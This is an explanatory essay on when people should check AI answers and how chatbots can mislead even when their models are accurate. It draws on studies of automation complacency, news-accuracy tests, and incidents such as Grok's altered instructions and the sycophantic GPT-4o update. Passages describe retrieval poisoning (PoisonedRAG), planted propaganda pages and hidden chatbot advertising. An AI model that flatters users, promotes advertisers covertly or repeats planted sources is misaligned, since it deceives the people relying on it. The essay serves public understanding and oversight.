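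The artificial settings could bias the results in either direction. Participants may accept wrong advice because mistakes have no consequences, or they may examine it more closely than usual because they know researchers are watching. Simulated AIs also make unrealistic mistakes. Srinivasan and Thomason decided at random whether their AI would be right on each problem, so it could contradict itself on two nearly identical ones. A real system's mistakes tend to follow patterns that users could learn.

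The age of the systems is a bigger problem. Fregosi's AI was designed to be right half the time. The quiz agents were right on 30 to 80% of questions and ran on much weaker models than those now in use. A more accurate AI changes which mistake matters most, even if people behave as before. Suppose that when someone disagrees with an AI, she rejects 10% of its right advice and accepts half of its wrong advice.

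| How often the AI is right when they disagree | Right advice rejected, per 1,000 disagreements | Wrong advice accepted, per 1,000 disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 70 | 150 |
| 97% | 97 | 15 |

A researcher studying her would conclude that she relies too much on the weaker AI and too little on the stronger one, although her habits haven't changed. A warning to be more careful would probably help her with the weaker AI and hurt her with the stronger one, unless the 15 remaining mistakes were much more harmful than the 97.

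Her habits might change, though. People watch a machine less closely when it rarely fails, so she might accept nearly all of the stronger AI's wrong advice. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to recognise, because developers will have found and fixed many of the obvious ones. None of the experiments here tested people for months with a system that is right 97% of the time, so they can't show which of these changes would matter more.

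## When is an answer worth checking?

Someone who checks every answer from a system that is right 97% of the time will find nothing wrong at least 97 times in 100. Checks cost time or money, so she has to decide which answers deserve one. A simple rule is to check when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error, *L* is the loss she avoids by catching it, and *c* is the cost of the check.

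Suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI system to copy amounts from suppliers' invoices into the accounts. The system gets 4% of entries wrong, and a wrong entry costs the firm £500 on average. Comparing an entry with the invoice takes £5 worth of her time and catches 80% of errors. Each check saves an average of 0.04 × 0.8 × £500 = £16, which is more than it costs. If the system got only 1% of entries wrong, a check would save £4, which is less than it costs. Checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above £5 ÷ (0.8 × £500), or 1.25%.

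For the woman with the verapamil, the break-even rate is much lower. Suppose a call to a pharmacist also takes £5 worth of time and catches 95% of errors. If one wrong answer in ten would put her in hospital, and she would pay £20,000 to avoid that, the average loss from a wrong answer is £2,000. The call is then worth making if the chatbot is wrong more than about once in 380 answers, so she should call even if she is confident that it is right 99% of the time.

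People can easily overestimate how many errors a check will catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At that catch rate, the bookkeeper's check would save £8.80 instead of £16. If she also queried 10% of correct entries, and each false alarm cost £20 to sort out, the check would cost £6.92 instead of £5, leaving a net saving of only £1.88.

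Noticing an error also helps only if the person acts on it. The experts rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, and did so about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%). But they caught 55% of the largest errors and only 29% of the smallest. If more serious errors are generally easier to spot, a calculation that uses one average catch rate for all errors will understate the benefit of checking.

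### Do people check when it pays?

People seem to follow something like this rule without calculating anything. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is often a choice, and that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain. In one of their maze experiments, 114 people earned a bonus of one cent per correct answer on half of the mazes and 50 cents on the other half. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers on the 50-cent mazes.

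Making the answer easier to check also helped. When the AI's route turned blue wherever it went through a wall, the 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the AI's wrong answers. In another experiment, participants could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get an explanation with the AI's answer. They gave up about 19 credits more for a route drawn on the maze than for a written description. Those 19 credits were worth less than two cents, so the result shows which explanation people found easier to use, but it is weak evidence of how much they would give up when more is at stake.

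Surveys suggest that people outside the laboratory check for similar reasons, though not consistently. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of respondents said high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check, but people did not verify answers systematically. These figures are self-reported, so people may check less than they say.

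A participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) described roughly the right rule for when to check an answer. They were more likely to verify it the more harm a mistake could do, the less they could judge it from their own knowledge, and the more illogical it seemed. Another participant checked only answers that seemed wrong or unclear. This saves effort but misses every error that looks plausible, and most errors will look plausible to a user who knows little about the subject.

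### Learning the error rate

To use the rule, the bookkeeper needs an estimate of how often the system is wrong. Suppose she picks *n* entries at random, checks them and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, she can rule out any error rate that would make the chance less than 5%. The borderline rate satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

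Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A hundred checks with no errors therefore support an error rate below 3%, and 300 support a rate below 1%. The 95% confidence level means that if the error rate were 3% or more, at most about one in 20 runs of 100 checks would find no errors.

Even a good system, with a true error rate of exactly 1%, gets through 300 checks without an error only about 5% of the time. The bookkeeper can replace the 3 in the formula with 4.7 if she finds one error, or with 6.3 if she finds two. One error in 300 checks therefore supports the claim that the error rate is below 1.6%.

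The result is an upper limit and usually well above the best guess. If the bookkeeper started by considering every error rate equally likely, her best estimate after 100 clean checks would be 1 in 102, or just under 1%. At that rate, a further check would save about £3.90 on average, less than the £5 it costs. At the upper limit of 3%, it would save £12. Using the upper limit makes sense when an error could ruin the firm or injure someone, but for ordinary invoices it leads to too much checking. Three hundred checks cost her £1,500, so many firms that use the same system would do well to share the results of one test.

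The 3/*n* rule assumes that the checks are a random sample, that the system stays the same, and that the checks can detect the errors, but each of these assumptions is often false.

To estimate how often the system makes mistakes, the bookkeeper needs to check a random sample of invoices. She may prefer to check printed ones because they are quick to read. Suppose that 10% of the invoices are handwritten, and that the system gets 30% of those wrong but makes no mistakes on printed ones. Its overall error rate is 3%, yet she could check a thousand printed invoices without finding an error. The checks also have to be independent. If she checks a hundred invoices with the same layout from one supplier, she learns little more than whether the system can read that layout.

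If the operator silently replaces the model, a user's old checks no longer support the same limit. Users may also be slow to adjust when a system's reliability changes. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants worked with an automated aid whose reliability rose or fell during the experiment. Their trust did not follow the changes, even though they got immediate feedback on their performance.

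If a check catches 80% of errors, 100 checks that find none support only the claim that the error rate is below 3.75%, because the limit becomes 3/(0.8 × *n*). This correction works only if the check has some chance of catching each kind of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and together they found 93. The remaining seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Similarly, a patient who checks every sentence of a chatbot's answer against a leaflet may not notice that the answer left out a warning about kidney disease.

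AI coding agents write code, but they also run commands and read files. An agent might delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code would not catch it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and get tired of approving requests, but the survey can't establish the reason.

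### Why attention fades as machines improve

People should check less as a system gets better, because each check then saves less. The danger is that they keep checking without paying attention. Suppose the bookkeeper's system improves from a 4% error rate to 2%, but she gets bored and her catch rate falls from 80% to 30%. The share of all entries that are wrong and get past her rises from 0.8% to 1.4%, so the accounts contain more errors than they did with the worse system. Each check now saves only £3, which is less than it costs.

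Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people who supervise automated factories and aircraft tend to stop paying attention. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators also stop monitoring a machine effectively when it has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers may ask them to keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert operators to problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

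Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. Operators lose the skills they would need to take over, because they no longer practise them. When they do have to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

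In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether people become complacent about automation. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system watched for malfunctions and sometimes missed one. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were much worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions the system missed.

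This suggests that people stop watching a machine when its performance doesn't change. It isn't quite evidence that better machines make people less vigilant, because the constant group included people whose system was constantly poor. When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected its failures very efficiently, whatever its reliability. So complacency seems to depend partly on what else demands people's attention, and most people who use an AI system have other work. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure it. The training Bainbridge recommended therefore probably won't keep operators vigilant, even if it preserves their ability to take over.

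Recent evidence from code review is suggestive but harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each reviewer's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

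Well-founded trust could also explain this. Reviewers with good reason to expect fewer errors should spend less effort looking for them, and they will write fewer comments if there are fewer faults to comment on. Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, arguing that reviewers who had merely learned that the code was good would approve more of it but inspect it as closely as before. A better argument for habit is that approval rose with each reviewer's experience more than with the calendar date, since updates to an agent reach all its reviewers at about the same time. But Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality and accept that it may have improved. To settle the question, researchers would need to count the faults that reviewers let through.

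### Everything, a sample, or the suspicious ones?

If the bookkeeper's attention is limited, she may do better to check a few entries properly than all of them badly. Suppose she has 1,000 entries, of which 2% contain errors. An error would cost £2,000 in any of the 100 large entries and £50 in any of the 900 small ones. Suppose also that 200 entries look odd, that these contain half of all the errors, and that odd-looking entries are equally common among large and small ones. If a check still costs £5 and catches 80% of errors, her options compare as follows.

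| What she checks | Number of checks | Cost | Average loss avoided | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 1,000 | £5,000 | £3,920 | −£1,080 |
| A random tenth | 100 | £500 | £392 | −£108 |
| Entries that look odd | 200 | £1,000 | £1,960 | £960 |
| All high-stakes entries | 100 | £500 | £3,200 | £2,700 |
| All high-stakes entries and 50 random others | 150 | £750 | £3,240 | £2,490 |

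Deciding what to check by the stakes works best here because she can see from the invoice how much an error would cost. Warning signs are less dependable. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw how uncertain an AI was about its output as a whole reported searching the internet for 51% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones. The difference is real but small. If 4% of a system's answers were wrong and people searched at these rates, only about 5% of the answers they looked up would be wrong. Participants who saw no uncertainty information, or saw it for each word or word fragment, didn't search significantly more when the AI was wrong.

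Random checks catch few errors, and in the last row of the table they lower the net gain by £210, but they give the bookkeeper some evidence about entries she would otherwise never look at. If she checks only entries that look odd, she can't find out how many errors look normal. Because each check catches only 80% of errors, fifty clean checks would support only the claim that fewer than 7.5% of the low-stakes entries are wrong. She can add more checks to the fifty each month, as long as the system doesn't change.

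*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compares two similar policies in a simulation of SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. Under one, staff review only the cases that an AI flags; under the other, they also carry out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. With a weaker AI, 17 jurisdictions reached the target under the first policy and 25 under the second. With a stronger AI that flagged every error it was capable of detecting, the numbers rose to 21 and 27. Using the weaker AI with ordinary reviews therefore worked better than reviewing only the stronger AI's flags, partly because even the stronger AI could not detect some kinds of error. But under the combined policy, flagged cases got no ordinary review afterwards, so if a reviewer failed to correct a flagged error, nobody looked at it again.

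Another option is to keep the same checking policy but reduce the harm from mistakes and the effort of checking. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give coding agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. A mistake does less harm if the developer can undo it, and a check takes less effort and catches more if she can easily see what the agent did.

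### Does someone who checks still trust?

Annette Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. If someone who secretly follows a friend's car home no longer trusts him, a bookkeeper who checks every entry presumably doesn't trust the system either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Faulkner sees a tension between trust and evidence, because if we need evidence to believe that someone will do something, we don't really trust them to do it. He thinks that too much reflection can undermine trust, though it is hard to say how much is too much.

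Other philosophers hold that trusting someone to do something involves believing that they will do it. On their view, a successful check can strengthen trust by giving the person who trusts another reason for that belief. J. Adam Carter argues that planning for failure, such as insuring a car before lending it to a teenager, is compatible with trust. One explanation is that insurance limits the damage if the teenager crashes, whereas a parent who follows the car is trying to prevent the teenager from betraying their trust.

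Checking a chatbot's answer is like insurance, because it can't make the answer more likely to have been right. When the woman opens the leaflet, she can only avoid the harm if the answer was wrong. Faulkner could reply that if she won't believe the answer until the leaflet confirms it, she isn't depending on the chatbot's word, only using it to find out what to look up. This reply seems right about someone who checks every answer before acting on it, but it is much weaker against random sampling. A bookkeeper who checks one entry in twenty depends on the system for the other nineteen, and she can take Nguyen's unquestioning attitude towards them.

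Another reason not to check on people is that it can affect how they feel and behave. A friend who discovers that someone followed him home will probably be hurt. Trusting people can also make them more trustworthy, which is why parents sometimes give a teenager an important task before the teenager has earned that trust. A chatbot doesn't become more accurate when its user stops checking, so someone who checks it constantly loses only time and convenience.

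Trust and monitoring can increase together. Wu and colleagues cite records of millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Compared with new users, experienced users more often let the agent act without asking permission, but they also interrupted it more often. In Wu's own survey, developers stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested. The experienced users may have come to trust the agent to carry out individual steps, but not to decide what the work is for.

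## How can a system mislead when its model is accurate?

Suppose researchers have tested a model thoroughly and found that it correctly reports that verapamil and Paxlovid interact. The woman can still get a wrong answer from a chatbot that uses it. The search tool may give the model a bad page, or someone at the company may have changed the hidden instructions. An update may have made the model agree with her too readily, or an advertiser may have paid for a mention. Users noticed some faults of this kind within hours, but others could continue for years.

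### Bad sources

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it credited the broadcaster with opinions the broadcaster hadn't expressed.

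They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The four assistants were about equally accurate, with significant errors of fact or quotation in 18 to 22% of answers, but they differed greatly in how well their sources supported their claims. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each.

Some of the factual errors came from bad sources. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk with jokes from a satirical radio programme, presented as fact. In other cases the model misused a good source. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death. The study doesn't separate these two kinds of error, so it can't show how many mistakes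 a better search tool would have prevented.

An answer could count towards the 45% for missing context or citing no sources, so the figure isn't the share of answers that were false. The study had no comparison group, such as people using an ordinary search engine. The broadcasters asked each assistant to use their own reporting where possible, which gave it an extra chance to fail. They also have a commercial interest in how AI companies treat news. Raters may have differed in strictness. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, found significant problems in 53% of its answers and the BBC in 37%, although both tested in English. The BBC's figure includes some extra questions, which may explain part of the gap.

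The BBC's figure had been 51% in a round six months earlier. The two rounds aren't quite comparable, because the first used paid versions of some assistants and the second had fewer questions about breaking news. Researchers repeated the study in Poland and presented similar results in January 2026, according to Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026). The EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), though the assistants had changed considerably by then.

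A newer test gives a better impression of current chatbots. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes how Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots usually answered correctly and avoided repeating well-known myths. But several gave an out-of-date figure for asylum seekers' weekly allowance, £8.86 instead of £9.95. Several also changed their answer from day to day when asked when England last won a major football trophy, sometimes giving 2022 instead of the correct 2025.

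Correct arithmetic can still produce a misleading answer. When asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini took the 14,526 arrivals reported up to 1 August, subtracted July's 2,316 and answered 12,210. The total also included arrivals on 1 August, which Gemini did not subtract. A user who checked the arithmetic would not have found the error, because the subtraction itself was correct.

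### Planted sources

Other people can put false pages where a search tool will find them. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues tested such an attack by adding five texts per question to a database of millions, and the models gave the attackers' chosen answer about 90% of the time. However, the researchers wrote each text to match one question, and the search tool did not favour reputable publishers.

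The results are less alarming for real products. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, to write 30 questions about falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Every chatbot that was asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, rejected the premise. Across all the questions, chatbots debunked the falsehood about three quarters of the time. Search engines failed to challenge it more often than chatbots did, counting a search as a failure if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information.

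The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them, so avoiding propaganda sites doesn't explain why the chatbots did better. They seem to have compared such sites with other sources or drawn on information from their training. A model can therefore make up for a bad source as well as repeat it. The AI summaries above search results were less successful. Google's usually debunked the falsehoods, but Microsoft Bing's usually didn't, and the summaries as a group failed more often than ordinary search results.

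Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and links. The first objection is a fair point about how often chatbots mislead people overall, but it is less relevant to planted sources, because propagandists need to mislead only the people who ask about their subject. If the subject is obscure, there may be few accurate pages to contradict theirs.

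A government can also influence what a model learns in training. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models spoke more favourably of China's government when researchers asked in Chinese than when they asked the same questions in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of Chinese-language media. This can happen without a search tool retrieving a planted page, so a user who checks the cited links may find nothing wrong with them.

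### Changed instructions

On 14 May 2025, someone at Elon Musk's company xAI changed the hidden instructions of its chatbot, Grok. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that Grok then brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of the social network X, even when they had asked about something unrelated. The replies resulted from the new instructions, not from a change in the underlying model. According to xAI's statement, quoted by VentureBeat, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, broke the company's policies and bypassed its review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review and monitor Grok around the clock.

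xAI didn't name the person responsible or reveal what happened to them. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, as The Decoder (2025) noted. In that case, users discovered that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Even if both changes were unauthorised, the second shows that xAI hadn't adequately protected the instructions after the first.

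People noticed the May change quickly because Grok answered a question about baseball by talking about South Africa, and because it posts many of its replies publicly on X, where thousands of people can compare them. The February instruction was harder to spot because it only made Grok leave something out. A small change to a private chatbot, like the added reminder in the painkiller test, would be even harder to spot because each user sees one plausible answer and has nothing to compare it with.

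Publishing a system's instructions helps outsiders find the cause of a problem, but it doesn't prevent one. When Grok began praising Hitler in July 2025, its instructions were already public, and they included a new directive not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the directive. The data-ethics lecturer Patrick Hall told NPR that models don't precisely understand their instructions, so someone who reads such a directive can't reliably predict its effect. xAI later blamed a change to other software that fed into Grok, not the language model itself.

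### An update that pleased its users

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it isn't true. A sycophantic model can do very well on a factual exam because nobody disputes its answers there. Omni's *Studie* describes research by UNESCO and University College London in which AI models got simple facts about climate change right but repeatedly backed down when users objected to a correct answer.

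Suppose a chatbot correctly warns 95 of 100 users about a drug interaction. Twenty of those 95 object, perhaps because a friend took both drugs without harm, and the chatbot backs down with ten of them. Only 85 users then end the conversation with a correct answer. These ten already believed something false, so they needed the warning most.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. Users complained within days, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. That May, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* why its testing had not stopped the release.

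OpenAI had made several changes at once, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed each change had looked helpful alone but that together they had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The new version did well on standard tests, and a small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results. Its researchers were already studying sycophancy, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured it.

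The trial was a poor safeguard because, like the training, it relied on what users liked. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on those ratings makes a model more flattering, and the model then does better in a trial that measures whether people like it. The expert testers were a more independent check because their job was to criticise the model. OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to them, and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics are good.

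### Advertising

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label ads, keep them separate from answers, and not let them influence those answers. It also promised not to sell users' data to advertisers or show ads near sensitive topics such as health. If OpenAI keeps these promises, the woman shouldn't see an ad for a blood-pressure drug beside the answer about verapamil.

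She can check whether a labelled ad appears, but not whether advertising affects the answer itself. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product recommendations into its answers and tested it with 179 people. Participants struggled to detect the ads and preferred answers with hidden advertising. The chatbot was built for research, so the experiment doesn't suggest that OpenAI or any other company hides ads this way, only that users' satisfaction would be poor evidence that none does.

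A company could also favour advertisers without inserting any ads. Suppose a chatbot recommends one brand of blood-pressure monitor in 20% of its answers, and this rises to 25% after the manufacturer becomes an advertiser. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 1,100 answers from before the deal and as many from after it. Even if the researcher detected the rise, it might have happened because the manufacturer brought out a better monitor. A regulator with access to the company's contracts and internal tests could more easily find out whether the deal was the cause.

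The incentive can also work without a deliberate plan. An employee might compare two versions of a model and keep the one that earns more, without knowing that it earns more because it mentions advertisers more often. OpenAI's managers could then sincerely believe that they had kept their promise. The GPT-4o case shows how this can happen, since nobody at OpenAI intended to make the model flatter users.

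### The arithmetic of a chain

A chatbot's answer can depend on several links holding at once. Suppose its sources are sound 95% of the time, its instructions do no harm 95% of the time, and the model uses both correctly 95% of the time. If the links fail independently, and the answer is good only when all three hold, the chance of a good answer is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857

or about 86%. Each link fails only one time in 20, but about one answer in seven fails somewhere. With five such links, the figure falls to 77%.

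Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, measured a real chain of this kind. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* (2026) describes how he asked seven chatbots for Québec's main news every day for a month, with a link for each story. Only 311 of the 839 links (37%) led to an actual article, and 142 of those articles (46%) matched the chatbot's summary. Multiplying the two rates gives 17%, the share of links that passed both tests. This doesn't assume that the two tests are independent, because Roy measured the second rate only among links that had passed the first test.

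Links generally don't fail independently. If three links each fail 5% of the time, the chain holds 95% of the time when they always fail together and 85% of the time when no two ever fail together. Independent links would give 86%, which is near the bottom of this range, so someone who assumes independence will usually underestimate how often a chain holds.

The news study shows such an overlap. Across the four assistants, 31% of answers had significant problems with sourcing, 20% with accuracy and 14% with context. If these problems had been independent, 53% of answers would have had at least one of them. The EBU and BBC found that only 45% had a significant problem of any kind, even counting the two kinds this calculation leaves out. The pattern also holds for each assistant separately, so Gemini's poor sourcing doesn't explain it. Often a single fault led to several others. For example,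 when Gemini treated a satirical programme as news, its answer had the wrong source, the wrong tone and no useful context.

Links can also correct each other, as the chatbots did when they rejected propaganda, so the simple calculation is too pessimistic. A more worrying consequence of shared causes is that failures happen together. Suppose a million people a day ask a chatbot whether verapamil interacts with Paxlovid. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 10,000 people get a wrong answer every day. If instead a mistake by the operator makes every answer wrong on 1% of days, the daily average is still 10,000, but on three or four days a year all million people get a wrong answer. On those days, a user who compares answers with a friend on the same chatbot will find that they agree.

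OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time of the GPT-4o update. No doctor or newspaper editor could change overnight what so many people hear. Central control also lets a company fix a fault quickly, and OpenAI withdrew the update for everyone within a few days. Thousands of pharmacists would be unlikely to pick up a bad habit all at once, but correcting one they shared would take years of retraining.

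Systems from different companies can also make the same mistake. In another trial, Full Fact showed chatbots an AI-generated picture of a damaged cabin window on a Ryanair flight, and most wrongly identified it as real. Marchal and colleagues expect AI systems to depend more on one another as agents get more of their information from other agents.

### Who would notice, and when?

Users, researchers and regulators can each observe different parts of the system. The regulator's column below assumes that regulators have the legal power to demand documents, though this power varies by country.

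| Link | A user | An outside researcher | A regulator | When the fault might come to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outdated sources | The cited pages and their dates | Whether answers keep up with official figures | Error rates by language and country | Within a day if someone tests that question, otherwise perhaps months |
| Planted sources | Whether she recognises the cited site | Networks of sites repeating one falsehood | Who pays for the sites, if they are within its reach | When someone investigates that falsehood |
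| Instructions | Odd replies, and the text if the operator publishes it | Sudden changes in answers to fixed questions | Who changed the text, and who approved it | The same day for Grok in May 2025; perhaps never for a subtle change |
| Updates | A change in tone or quality | Differences between versions, if the old one is still available | Tests the company ran before release | A few days for GPT-4o |
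| Advertising | Labelled ads | Whether advertisers' products come up more often | Contracts, revenue targets and internal experiments | Possibly never without a comparison or a leak |

People were quickest to discover faults that looked strange or annoyed them, but neither quality has much to do with how dangerous a fault is. If a chatbot raised South Africa in every conversation, the woman would find it useless and stop using it. If it instead left out one drug warning, it would seem to work perfectly, and if she became ill, she might blame Covid.

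Even users who notice a mistake in an AI summary may wrongly blame the news source. In BBC research that the EBU and BBC cite, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. A broadcaster can therefore lose its audience's trust over a story it reported correctly. Users who see no mistake may have little reason to look for one, since just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

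Researchers can look for faults systematically, but they are often slow. The journalists in the news study collected their last answers in June 2025 and published the results in October, after OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's default model. The EBU (2025) wants to repeat the research on a rolling basis and has pressed regulators to enforce existing laws on information and digital services. Full Fact finds errors faster by questioning chatbots daily, and publicising the errors can help to correct them. In its trial with false claims circulating online, it recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots began answering correctly within days, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept repeating the error.

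Fixing a reported answer doesn't necessarily fix its cause. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. This helped people who asked those questions, but anyone who repeated the test would get a better result even if Bing still failed on 30 new falsehoods. Researchers therefore need to keep some questions secret or write new ones each time.

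A daily test is also much better at finding broad faults than narrow ones. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot 300 varied questions a day, and its error rate rises from 5% to 8% after an update. She will see about 24 mistakes a day instead of 15, and after a few days she can be fairly sure something has changed. But if the update affects only answers about blood-pressure drugs, and only one of her 300 questions is about them, she will see at most one extra mistake a day, which looks like ordinary variation. To catch the fault, someone would have to test that subject separately, and would need a reason to choose it before anyone had been harmed.

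## What evidence supports an AI company's claims about its systems?

The woman with the verapamil can't see whether anyone tested the chatbot's latest update on drug interactions, or whether an advertiser influenced her answer. The company that runs the chatbot could tell her, but it also wants her to keep using the product. How much she should believe the company depends on the evidence for its claims.

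By 2020, AI developers had published many ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to find out whether the developers followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed that developers make *verifiable claims*, statements definite enough to be false, which outsiders can weigh against evidence. "We tried this version on 300 drug pairs before release, and it missed four interactions" would be a verifiable claim, while "We take safety seriously" is too vague. Brundage and colleagues also recommended ways to produce the evidence, such as outside audits, payments to people who find safety problems, and shared records of incidents.

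Their approach suggests ranking evidence by how hard it would have been to produce if the claim were false. A company can call its chatbot safe whether or not it is, so she learns almost nothing from the statement alone. She learns more from a test result, but how much depends on who controls the test. Suppose she thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. A true claim passes any given test 95% of the time, and a false one 10%. If an outsider picks one test and publishes the result whatever it is, a pass raises the probability that the claim is true to about 90%. If the company privately runs ten unrelated tests and publishes only one that it passed, a false claim has a 65% chance of passing at least one, so the published pass raises the probability only to about 61%.

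| Evidence | What the company would have to do if the claim were false | How it can still mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare statement | Make it anyway | Vague wording leaves nothing to disprove |
| Published policy | Publish rules that it expects to break or change | The company interprets the rules and can revise them |
| Self-run tests | Choose lenient tests or leave out bad results | Outsiders see only what the company publishes |
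| Tests others can repeat | Train the model for the test, or pick a flawed one | A repeatable result can measure the wrong thing |
| Outside evaluation with access | Hide the problem from people who are looking for it | Evaluators may need permission to publish |
| Audit with power to publish | Hide the problem, or redact it and accept public complaints | Redactions can remove the evidence that readers need |
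| Legal duty with penalties | Risk fines or lawsuits | The duty may not cover the claim, or nobody may enforce it |

The order is a rule of thumb, since a good public test is stronger evidence than a careless audit. Events in 2026 exposed weaknesses in most of the kinds of evidence listed.

### Benchmarks that anyone could run

AI companies often support claims about a model with its score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of problems for comparing models. For programming, the standard one was SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 problems came from a real fault that programmers had fixed in a public software project. The model had to write its own fix, which passed if it satisfied tests the model couldn't see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers examine each of 1,699 candidate problems and throwing out the bad ones.

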